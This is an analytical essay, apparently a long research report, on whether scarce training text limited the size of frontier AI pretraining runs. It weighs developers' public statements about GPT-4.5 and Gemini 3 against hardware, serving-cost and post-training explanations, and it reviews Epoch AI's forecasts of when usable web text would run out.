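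The ratio of 40 for dense models may also be slightly high. Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B by fitting a parabola to the losses at each level of compute, a method that can misjudge the best size even with perfect data. *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* estimates that it gave Llama 3 too few parameters, a mistake equivalent to 6.5% of the model's training compute. A larger model would have used fewer tokens for the same compute.

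Developers short of text could also have made their models less sparse. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports small experiments in which sparse models were trained for up to 16 epochs on up to 2.6 billion unique tokens. With a fixed amount of text, loss was lowest at about 50% sparsity; models that use one expert in 8 or 32 are much sparser. Sparsity also delayed the point at which repeating text stopped helping, which makes it less likely that inactive experts make repetition more harmful.

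Abnar and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss, those with fewer active parameters did worse on reading comprehension. A shortage of tokens would lead a developer to use more active parameters, so the resulting model might be better at some tasks than a model with the same loss but fewer active parameters.

### What if the developer wanted a model that was cheap to run?

Overtraining creates the largest shortages. Epoch AI describes Llama 3 70B as overtrained tenfold, compared with the Chinchilla ratio of 20. A run of 10^26 FLOP at the same ratio of about 200 tokens per parameter would need 58 trillion tokens, which four passes through Llama 3's text would just about provide. But tenfold overtraining relative to the newer estimates takes much more:

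| Overtrained run | Tokens needed (trillions) | Active parameters wanted (billions) | Active parameters with 60 trillion tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, dense (r = 400) | 82 | 200 | 280 |
| 10^26 FLOP, sparse (r = 1,200) | 140 | 120 | 280 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, dense (r = 400) | 140 | 350 | 830 |

In the sparse case, training a larger model on only 60 trillion tokens would lower the loss, but each use of the model would take about 2.4 times as much compute. Four passes through 36 trillion tokens would have been just enough for all three runs.

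But the developer might refuse to serve a model with more than 120 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size on 60 trillion tokens takes only about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the compute it had planned to use. This is the most plausible way for a shortage of text to have limited the size of a run in the period. It requires a developer that strongly prefers a model that is cheap to serve and is unwilling to make nine or ten passes through its text.

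### Were mathematics and code short?

A total of 15 trillion tokens may also include too little of some kinds of text. With Llama 3's data mix, a dense run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 6.5 trillion tokens of mathematics and reasoning and 4.4 trillion of code. Meta could have supplied both with less than two passes through its own text, if that text contained no repeats.

Developers that relied on public collections had far less. The new mathematical collection that Hugging Face built for SmolLM2 had at most 54 billion tokens, so reaching 6.5 trillion would take about 120 passes. Four passes over it would supply less than 1% of the run's tokens. Microsoft had 820 billion tokens of code for Phi-4, some of them synthetic, and would need only five or six passes to reach 4.4 trillion.

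Muennighoff and colleagues suggest stretching a limited supply of English text eightfold by adding an equal amount of code and repeating the mixture four times. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens already include code, so a developer could not count the gain from adding code again. The experiment tested code as a substitute for English, so it doesn't show that ordinary web pages can replace mathematical text.

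Developers with neither their own collection of mathematical text nor a good way to generate more therefore had too little of it at every run size considered here. That would have made their models worse at mathematics, but they could still have trained them for just as long by using a smaller share of mathematical text.

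## What did the developers say was limiting them?

The strongest testimony that data had become a limit comes from OpenAI staff who trained GPT-4.5. In a recorded discussion in April 2025, they said that data now limited them in some respects, whereas compute had been the main limit on earlier models. Yet they had just finished a run roughly ten times the size of GPT-4's, and OpenAI's chief research officer had said it performed as predicted. Other well-known statements, such as Ilya Sutskever's talk on "peak data", were about the future of pretraining and did not describe a run that a lack of text had made smaller.

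### OpenAI's discussion of GPT-4.5

In *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed GPT-4.5 with three people who had worked on it. Alex Paino worked on pretraining data and led the machine-learning side, Amin Tootoonchian was responsible for the computing systems, and Daniel Selsam worked on data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text.

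One participant said that compute had largely constrained research through GPT-4. Starting with GPT-4.5, he said, there were "some aspects of the data where we are much more data bound". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* (machine-made notes on the recording) and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* both include another remark, without naming the speaker: "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce."

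The speakers knew how much text OpenAI had and how the run had gone. They had little reason to play down the need for chips, since OpenAI was planning enormous data centres at the time. Selsam's job may have inclined him to stress data, but none of the speakers was using a shortage to excuse a failed model. They were proud of GPT-4.5 and said users had liked it more than expected.

They also worried about how well models learn from text. The transformer, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, uses data very productively, but one participant said there was "a ceiling to how deep of an insight it can gain". Selsam estimated that people learn language from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than models do. At the lower figure, a model as efficient as a person could learn from 150 million tokens what now takes 15 trillion.

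OpenAI hoped to close some of this gap with many small improvements of 10% or 20% each. Ten improvements of 15% would together make a text dataset as useful for training as one about four times its size.

### What "some aspects of the data" leaves open

Text limited the run only if OpenAI would have made the run larger given more good text, and the participants did not say that it would have. "Some aspects" suggests a shortage of certain kinds of data. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* supports this reading, reporting that Paino wanted better ways to use limited data, especially in specific domains. But it is a summary rather than a transcript and doesn't name the domains, so it can't settle the question.

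The remark may also have been about research priorities. The speaker said that OpenAI's research used to address the problems of limited compute, and that the new situation had created excitement about using data better. A laboratory can move researchers to data efficiency because it expects text to limit its next model, even if it had enough text for the current one.

"No longer compute constrained" cannot mean that OpenAI had more chips than it could use, because the team needed more than one cluster could provide. It had to train across several clusters, which required changes to how the system kept track of the model's state. The team had planned the project around a large new cluster and started work about a year before the training run, and almost all of OpenAI contributed at some point.

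Even then, new hardware failed often early in the run, and at one point the estimated time to completion was about two years. The team fixed problems as training went on, including a rare bug in a basic summing function of PyTorch, the software library it used. Fixing that bug made several apparently unrelated faults disappear. To extend the run, OpenAI would have had to keep this system working for longer, however much text it had.

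The participants also considered how far ordinary pretraining could go if chips were unlimited but other problems remained. Deciphr AI's notes mention the possibility of reaching a "GPT-5.5" with what OpenAI already knew. By the company's convention, each whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase from more compute and better methods combined, so GPT-5.5 would be a hundred times beyond GPT-4.5.

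This was a guess in conversation and not a sound basis for a forecast. If a hundredfold increase came from compute alone, it would take ten times as many tokens at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, so better methods would presumably have to provide much of the gain. Still, the developers probably wouldn't have discussed such an increase if they thought they had already reached a hard limit on text. Their description sounds more like a soft limit, with shortages of particular kinds of data.

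### Did OpenAI build a bigger model because text was short?

Fortune (2025) reported that when GPT-4.5 launched, OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, and had not decided whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 to them. The prices suggest that GPT-4.5 had far more active parameters than GPT-4o, though companies also set prices for other reasons.

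A commenter under *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5* estimated how much training data the model needed compared with GPT-4o. The commenter assumed that GPT-4o was a run of 10^26 FLOP, overtrained tenfold to make it cheap to serve, and that GPT-4.5 was a compute-optimal run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 would then have had about five times as many parameters as GPT-4o but needed only about 60% as much data. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these figures. If they are roughly right, OpenAI already had enough tokens for GPT-4.5 when it trained GPT-4o, unless GPT-4.5 needed higher-quality data.

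OpenAI may have made GPT-4.5 so large because it lacked the text to overtrain a model on this scale and put the extra compute into parameters instead. Or it may have wanted the lowest loss it could get. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, came closer to the second explanation when he said that the company usually treated serving models cheaply as fairly separate from developing their abilities. But he was talking about OpenAI's models in general and did not say how it chose the size of GPT-4.5.

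OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4.5's training text. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists public data, data from partnerships, data made in-house and data from smaller models, but gives no quantities. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* links the data from smaller models to new methods for making the model follow human intentions, so these data may have mattered more in post-training than in pretraining.

The model's knowledge ended in October 2023, more than a year before its release. OpenAI evidently did not think it urgent to add the newest web pages, but that is weak evidence that it had plenty of text, because the web grows by perhaps 10% a year at most and some of the new pages were generated by language models.

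### Chen's denial of a wall

Chen had given a more confident account on the day of the launch. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that GPT-4.5 was proof that OpenAI could "continue the scaling paradigm". Kantrowitz asked whether adding similar amounts of compute and data still brought the same returns or whether the returns were tailing off. Chen answered that they were the same. He said that OpenAI had projected the new model's performance from its earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 was where it should be for the next order of magnitude.

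"The same returns" must mean the same *proportional* returns. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute, split optimally between model size and training data, lowers the reducible loss by about 34%. Another tenfold increase would remove 34% of what is left, which is a smaller absolute gain. A model can therefore match its projection exactly even though each further improvement of the same size takes more compute.

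Chen's claim is also consistent with a moderate shortage of text. If OpenAI had increased compute tenfold but had only half the optimal number of tokens, the reducible loss would have fallen by about 32% instead of 34%. With a quarter of the tokens, it would have fallen by about 25%, which OpenAI would surely have noticed. But if OpenAI already knew how much text it had, it could have allowed for this in its projections, and then even a serious shortage would not have made the results fall short of them.

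He had full access to the evidence and an interest in promoting the model, which OpenAI released a few hours after the interview. He also said users preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday use and almost 70% of the time for productivity and knowledge work. Those figures are weak evidence about the return on pretraining, because the two models could also differ in post-training.

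Chen's statement is hard to reconcile with a firm limit at or below GPT-4.5's size. It is broadly consistent with what his colleagues said in April, which was that pretraining had worked as expected up to that point and that they thought the next increase would depend more on data. Chen also named more data as one of the ingredients of scaling, along with compute and more efficient algorithms. He did not say where the next tenfold increase would come from.

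Chen also said the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 had been so long because OpenAI had largely focused on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. He added that OpenAI now had two ways to scale instead of one, and he did not mention text as a reason for the gap.

### Sutskever's "peak data"

Sutskever made the best-known claim about data in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He argued that pretraining as we know it would end because compute kept growing while data did not, since "we have but one internet". The Decoder, a news site, reports that he called this "peak data" and compared training data to fossil fuel.

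The growth rates support his basic point. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that keeps the same ratio of tokens to parameters needs about 2.2 times as many tokens each year. The web grows far more slowly, so developers must eventually run short of text unless they use it more efficiently or find other sources.

Sutskever's phrase "peak data" means that the stock of data has stopped growing. He gave no token figures, so the claim doesn't show how much of that stock developers had used. A developer that had collected a tenth of the usable web could still have done a run many times larger. The comparison with fuel is also imperfect, since a developer can train on the same text several times. The Decoder suggests that Sutskever was more concerned about the knowledge that models can extract from text, which repeating the text does not increase.

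Some reports made the claim sound more immediate. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes Sutskever as saying "we've run out", but a transcript of the talk has different wording. Computing's own summary is also milder than the quote, describing pretraining as rapidly approaching a ceiling.

Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company in May 2024. He would have known a great deal about GPT-4 and the early preparation for GPT-4.5, which began around the spring of 2023, but he had no inside knowledge of how the GPT-4.5 run turned out. By the time of the talk he was running Safe Superintelligence, which had more than $1 billion in funding but far less money than the leading laboratories. A small company with new ideas would have a better chance if larger pretraining runs were no longer the best way forward, so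 he had some interest in his conclusion, though that doesn't make his argument about growth rates wrong.

He suggested getting past the limit with AI agents, synthetic data and more computing when a model answers a question, though he called synthetic data a big challenge. In the talk, he predicted that text would limit pretraining but gave no evidence that any particular run in 2023 or 2024 had to be smaller.

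### Statements from Anthropic and Google

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic in a late 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. According to Marketing AI Institute, he saw no problem with continued scaling, though he said he could be wrong and unexpected barriers could appear. He seemed to expect synthetic data and better reasoning to keep progress going.

Amodei's forecast did not imply that human text was plentiful, since a developer that relies on synthetic data to continue scaling may well expect ordinary text to become scarce. He presumably knew what data Anthropic had, but his forecast covered the whole field, and his company depended on investors who believed in further scaling.

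Amodei was blunter in an interview with the Financial Times, saying "We don't see anything slowing down," as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow" for AI scaling*. By scaling he meant what he calls the "big blob of compute", which covers much more than pretraining on text. By that definition, progress could continue even if pretraining runs stopped growing.

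Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini models, sounded more cautious in late 2024. He said that making models bigger was no longer enough because each improvement took exponentially more effort and resources. Such diminishing returns would appear even with unlimited text, so his comment isn't evidence of a data shortage.

A year later, when Google released Gemini 3, Vinyals attributed its improvement over Gemini 2.5 to better pretraining and post-training. He wrote that the jump was as big as any Google had seen and that there were no walls in sight. A developer can improve pretraining without making a run larger, for example by changing the training method or selecting better text, so his statement doesn't prove that larger pretraining runs still paid off, though many people read it that way. Google did not publish Gemini 3's token count, so outsiders cannot tell how much more text it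 used, if any.

In a question-and-answer session after the launch, someone asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whether developers were running out of pretraining data. By one account, he didn't quite believe they were, and he pointed out that Gemini trained on only part of the available video. He said that Gemini 3's gains came from many small ideas, worth perhaps 3%, 5% or 8% each.

Dean also described pretraining as something like a zero-sum game, in which adding more text in one language, for instance, can leave less room for other data. In a general shortage, by contrast, a developer would welcome almost any additional text. There could still be shortages of particular kinds of text, since a developer may have too many ordinary web pages and still want more good text in certain fields.

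Dean was better placed than almost anyone to know what data Google had, but Google owns YouTube, so its position may not have been typical. Video can teach a model things that text does not, and transcripts add some text. A company without YouTube could not assume that it had as much data left to use. Dean was also defending his company's approach, and his answer was about data of all kinds. He could have been right that Google was not running out of data even if good new text had become hard to find.

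### Press reports about Orion

By the end of 2024 the press was treating the limits of pretraining as an established problem. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were "reportedly hitting the ceiling" with their newest models. This could mean either that good text was running short or that larger models had become too expensive for the improvement they offered. Reports from unnamed insiders are also hard to weigh, because readers cannot judge what those people had seen or why they were talking.

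Kantrowitz asked Chen about reports that OpenAI had stopped and restarted the GPT-4.5 run several times. Chen said this was common for all of OpenAI's large models, including GPT-4, because researchers pause a run to diagnose problems and sometimes intervene. Restarts are therefore poor evidence of a text shortage, though Chen did not rule out that some of the problems involved data.

Nusca (2025) noted in *What caused OpenAI's $19.6 billion pivot* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had announced the coming release of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 without saying specifically why GPT-5 had taken so long to develop.

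Axios' article on the launch, *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind*, stated without giving a source that models already used nearly all the data on the public internet. The evidence doesn't support this. The indexed web held an estimated 510 trillion tokens of raw text, and the highest training count that any developer had disclosed by then for a large open model was 18 trillion. OpenAI could have used several times as much as the open developers and still have been far from using nearly all the text on the web. The claim would be easier to defend if it referred only to the best text.

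Fortune wrote that GPT-4.5 would be the last OpenAI model built with the old method of pretraining ever bigger models on ever more data. Axios quotes OpenAI as calling it "our last non-chain-of-thought model", meaning that later models would reason step by step before answering. Reasoning models still start from a pretrained model because, as Chen said, a model needs knowledge before it can learn to reason.

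Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer before Chen, pointed to the better returns from reasoning, rather than a wall or a lack of text. He had inside knowledge of OpenAI's research and no longer had to promote its products. He observed that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems, and concluded that pretraining "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". He did not think pretraining was dead, but he thought reasoning still offered so many easy gains that pretraining would have to wait until the returns evened out.

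## What else could explain why run sizes grew so little?

Developers may have lacked the hardware for larger runs, found large models too expensive to serve, or got more improvement for their money from post-training. Each explanation, like a shortage of text, has to fit four facts. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with roughly ten times GPT-4's compute, then used less for GPT-5. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, kept training on more tokens. The large companies also kept spending more on chips.

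### Large clusters arrived late

Until 2024, nobody had the machines for a run much larger than GPT-4's. In June of that year, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that every released model was roughly at GPT-4's level because no company had managed to put much more compute into a single model. They estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 A100 chips, whose combined peak speed was 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about 16 times as much. At 40% of that speed, it would perform 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days.

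Such a cluster needs about 150 megawatts. No single data-centre building could supply that much power to a new cluster, so companies had to spread the chips across a campus. xAI converted an old factory in Memphis because it had few other options.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run probably lasted from May to September 2024, so OpenAI seems to have started about as soon as it had enough chips. Earlier clusters allowed only much smaller runs. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had 24,000 H100s, enough for about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, or four times GPT-4's compute. Most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which is not far below what that cluster allowed. Limits on hardware therefore explain the size of runs in 2023 and early 2024 quite well.

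Larger clusters also fail more often, because one broken chip can stop the whole job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Patel and Nishball estimate a similar interval, 26 minutes, from network link failures alone, assuming each link lasts five years on average. Their estimate looks pessimistic, since network switches and cables caused only 35 of the 419 interruptions.

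The damage from each failure can be small. If a developer saves the model every 100 steps and a step takes two seconds, a failure wastes at most 3.3 minutes of training, plus the time to restart. Chips can also recover the weights from each other's memory, which reduces the lost work to a single step. Meta kept training more than 90% of the time despite its interruptions.

GPT-4.5 was harder to train because it needed several clusters at once. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, an OpenAI employee discussing the run said their earlier system was "at the edge of what we could keep up with". He wanted better fault tolerance for the next tenfold increase, although a colleague had said the project was now more limited by some aspects of the data. Each may have named the problem closest to his own work.

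Hardware is a weaker explanation for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. OpenAI had already completed a run of GPT-4.5's size and could have done another. A much larger run would have been harder. Transformer cites estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and used 44% of its compute to serve customers, which would leave the equivalent of 280,000 chips. A three-month run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed about 190,000 of them, even in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise.

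OpenAI spent most of its research compute budget on experiments and other models rather than on its largest run. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips, running time and prices imply that the model's final run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, or 3% to 24% of that total. A longer run would have competed with the experiments and other models for money.

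Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of companies' leading clusters grew 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, performance grows 12-fold in two and a half years, compared with 56-fold if it had matched the compute trend of fivefold growth a year. To keep up with that trend, companies would have needed longer runs, less precise arithmetic or several clusters working together.

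### Large models cost more to use

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists the model's price for developers as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) gives GPT-4o's prices as $2.50 and $10, so GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much for input and 15 times as much for output.

Aaron Levie, whose company Box had tested GPT-4.5, told Axios that banks and large law firms would pay five or ten times as much for a better model for their most important work, but OpenAI was asking for a larger increase than that.

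OpenAI was also short of chips to run GPT-4.5. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reports that Altman kept the model from most subscribers for the first week because of this shortage. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) that it was unsure whether to keep offering the model to developers because it had to balance current services against building future models. It later withdrew GPT-4.5 and recommended GPT-4.1 or o3 instead, which both cost $2 per million input tokens.

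Memory is one reason large models are slow and expensive to run. Chips need quick access to all of a model's weights, including the experts that a token doesn't use. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so Meta had to split it between two servers, which exchange data more slowly than chips within one server do.

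Outside experts cited by Kahn guessed that GPT-4.5 had 4 or 5 trillion parameters in total. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights would fill seven or eight such servers, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Nvidia's newer NVL72 rack connects 72 chips with 192 gigabytes each, according to *I’ve Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain’t One* (2024). That makes 13.8 terabytes, enough for the whole model. These racks became available in large numbers only in 2025. In August of that year, Patel and Nishball still listed unreliability among the racks' problems in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025).

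Serving costs limit the size of a run only indirectly, because a developer with enough text can train a small model for longer. Using 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion active parameters would take 500 trillion tokens.

But even unlimited text would probably not have made such a run worthwhile. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, raising compute from GPT-4's level to 15 times that level on a model of this size lowers the reducible loss by about 15%. The same increase lowers it by 38% if parameters and tokens grow together from a compute-optimal starting point. A developer with a firm limit on model size would therefore have had good reason to use its chips for something else.

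A developer can also train a large model just to teach one that is cheaper to serve, as Meta did with Behemoth. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could have done this too, and says it is unclear how much serving costs influenced the size of GPT-5.

### Post-training offered more for less

Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 was smaller mainly because OpenAI had found a better use for its compute in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed reasoning methods that made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Tripling post-training added only about 2% to a model's training compute, because post-training had been so little of the total.

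Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could spend only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The estimate is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

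OpenAI's results at GPT-4.5's launch show that its advantage was uneven. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model that tmychow describes as 50 times cheaper.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| Science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
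| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every row and did far better than o3-mini on factual questions, but o3-mini scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 in mathematics. A company that wanted a model that was better at mathematics would have chosen reasoning training even if it had unlimited text for pretraining.

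This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at that scale would have needed many experiments, and each takes longer with a larger model because the model has to work through many practice tasks. It would also have needed good post-training data, which takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

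This account comes from outsiders, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. Epoch AI also allows that limited supplies of high-quality pretraining data, or of practice tasks for post-training, could make it harder than expected for runs to grow again. So its argument doesn't rule out some effect from scarce text.

Reasoning methods also came too late to explain why OpenAI's models stayed small in 2023 and early 2024. tmychow points to earlier improvements, such as better text at the end of pretraining, synthetic examples of how to follow instructions, and training on people's preferences. tmychow estimates that leading models from mid-2024 were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4 but at least comparable in performance. Patel and Nishball likewise wrote that OpenAI had put most of its additional compute into smaller, overtrained models that were cheaper to run.

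### How the explanations fit the same facts

| Fact | Hardware | Cost of use | Post-training | Scarce text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 | Fits well, since the run began when large clusters arrived | Did not prevent the run, but limited the model's use | Fits, since the run began before the new methods | Rules out a hard limit below this size |
| GPT-5 used less compute | Explains little by itself | Fits | Fits best | Explains little by itself |
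| Open-weight developers added tokens | Fits, since they trained small models on modest clusters | Fits, since longer training improves cheap models | Says little either way | Counts against a hard limit, but not against a soft one |
| Spending on chips rose | Fits | Fits, since serving needs chips | Fits, since experiments need chips | Says little, since chips have other uses |

A text shortage is least able to explain why GPT-5's pretraining run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI still had all the text it had used for GPT-4.5, so a shortage could have kept the run from growing but could not by itself have made it shrink. Scarce text could have contributed only in combination with something else. For example, if OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to have fewer active parameters so that it would be cheaper to serve, it would have needed more tokens than it used for GPT-4.5 to reach the same compute.

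The growth in open-weight developers' token counts is weaker evidence about whether text was scarce, because images, video and synthetic text could raise the counts even while good new human-written text was getting scarcer.

Rising spending on chips is compatible with all four explanations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its flagship model got smaller. Transformer reports that in 2025 Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in data centres for AI, and Alphabet raised its planned capital spending to $85 billion. A text shortage would not necessarily have reduced this spending, since pretraining was only one use for the chips.

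These explanations could all be partly true, and they reinforce each other. A chip shortage makes models that are expensive to serve less attractive and makes any saving from post-training more valuable.

### When scarce text looks like poor returns

The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the scaling laws still hold, meaning that a model's loss keeps falling predictably as parameters, text and compute increase. The second is that developers keep increasing the compute for their leading models at the same rate. The third is that each tenfold increase in compute still brings enough practical benefit to justify its cost.

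Ord thinks the scaling laws may well hold. But he believes growth in the leading models' pretraining compute has slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase now brings less benefit. He suggests text may be one reason. If developers had already used nearly all books, any text they added might mostly be things like Reddit comments.

He gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Each new batch of rhymes would make it better at predicting text from the same mixture, so its loss would keep falling, but it would learn almost nothing else of use. The scaling law would hold, but the developer would have little reason to pay for a larger run.

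Some evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 brought less practical benefit than OpenAI wanted. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had meant to call it GPT-5, but that the model never showed a big enough improvement across the board. By contrast, tmychow used the eight text-only Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend. That comparison is imperfect because Meta overtrained its small models and used distillation for at least one of them, and because OpenAI's post-training methods had improved since GPT-4.

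A soft limit on text would produce poor returns on larger pretraining runs. A developer could then choose post-training for purely economic reasons and never describe itself as short of text.

A simple shortage of tokens probably had too small an effect to explain why run sizes grew so little. By the Chinchilla formula, a run with only a quarter of the tokens it needs wastes about half of its compute, a factor of two. Epoch AI estimates the gain from reasoning methods at a factor of ten. Even with unlimited tokens of the same quality, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to put its next effort into post-training.

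A shortage of *good* text is harder to rule out, because the formula treats all tokens alike. Loss on a fixed set of high-quality text would help show whether the model was learning less from new training text. *GPT 4.5* reports that OpenAI had such a set in its private code, which no model had trained on and which one of its staff called its best test of this kind. If Chen had results like these in mind when he said that GPT-4.5 performed as projected, they would count against a sharp fall in what the model learned about code. They would be much weaker evidence about other subjects, or about whether the improvement was worth 15 to 30 times GPT-4o's price.

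## When would text limit larger runs?

Epoch AI's central forecast is that in about 2028 the largest training run will need as many tokens as the usable public web can supply. That run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 170 times the higher estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Sparse or overtrained models would need that many tokens sooner. But the token counts developers published in 2026 are well below what the forecast assumed for that year.

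### Crossing demand with supply

Villalobos and colleagues compared rapidly growing demand for text with a nearly flat supply, which they had estimated at 300 trillion effective tokens for the web. They projected demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. First, they extended the trend in dataset size across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. Second, they projected the compute of the largest runs and converted it to tokens, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. This second projection flattens after about 2030 because chips, electricity and money are limited.

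Demand for training text is projected to match supply at around 400 trillion tokens, with a median date of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A dataset growing 2.4-fold a year would go from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens in 4.2 years. A compute-optimal run on 400 trillion tokens would require 6 × (4 × 10^14)² ÷ 20, or 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP.

Demand for text grows so fast that even a large error in the estimated stock would change the date when text limits runs by only a few years. A stock ten times as large would delay that date by 2.6 years. Based on the historical trend alone, the low estimate of 100 trillion tokens gives a date of 2026 or 2027, and the high estimate of 1,000 trillion gives 2029.

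Overtraining brings forward the date when text would limit runs. Fivefold overtraining requires √5, or about 2.2, times as many tokens for the same compute. Demand for tokens grows by roughly that much in a year, so the date moves to 2027. The largest run the text can support shrinks to about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. With hundredfold overtraining, Epoch AI puts the date at 2025. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens support a run of only 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4.5. But Villalobos and colleagues note that developers overtrain their largest models less, because it is so expensive, so 2025 was an unlikely date for the frontier as a whole.

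The demand curve also leaves out GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, two of the most important models, because OpenAI and Google did not publish their dataset sizes. The researchers could only infer from compute that each used roughly 13 trillion tokens.

They also assumed that models would not learn more from each token. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If all of that improvement came from better use of text, it would cancel the growth in demand for text, but nobody knows how much of it does.

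### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

Epoch AI's first forecast, by Villalobos and colleagues in 2022, included two projections of when high-quality text would run out. The medians were early and mid-2024, and both 90% intervals ended in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that the text would run out "before 2026", which reflects the late end of their range. Epoch wrote in a 2024 post that they had predicted 2024, which reflects the middle.

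For low-quality text, the medians were 2032 and 2040. Based on a poll of Epoch's staff, the researchers also estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They evidently thought developers could use up the text without having to stop scaling.

The forecast for high-quality text was wrong, mainly because it underestimated supply. It put the stock at 10 trillion tokens, but Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, and other developers soon used more than twice as many. If demand grows at the same rate, raising the estimated stock to 300 trillion tokens delays the date when text runs out by 3.9 years, which accounts for the forecast's change from 2024 to 2028.

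The estimated date could change again. The amount of text that developers have extracted from Common Crawl suggests an effective stock of 75 to 190 trillion tokens, which training runs would fully use in 2026 or 2027.

### Sparse models would run short sooner

In December 2024 Vladimir Nesov expected that a shortage of text would not seriously interfere with training runs below 6 × 10^27 FLOP. He assumed 50 trillion usable tokens, five passes through them, and a dense model trained on 60 tokens per parameter. He thought developers might reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP with 15 passes and some loss of quality.

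He was less optimistic a few months later, after Abnar and colleagues had published their measurements of mixture-of-experts models. *Slowdown After 2028* uses 240 tokens per active parameter, four times his earlier ratio. At that ratio, the same 250 trillion tokens support a run only a quarter as large, about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

Nesov considers two future runs. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene was to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, enough for a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A system costing $140 billion could support a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 or 2029. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the first run would need 400 trillion tokens and the second about 1,400 trillion.

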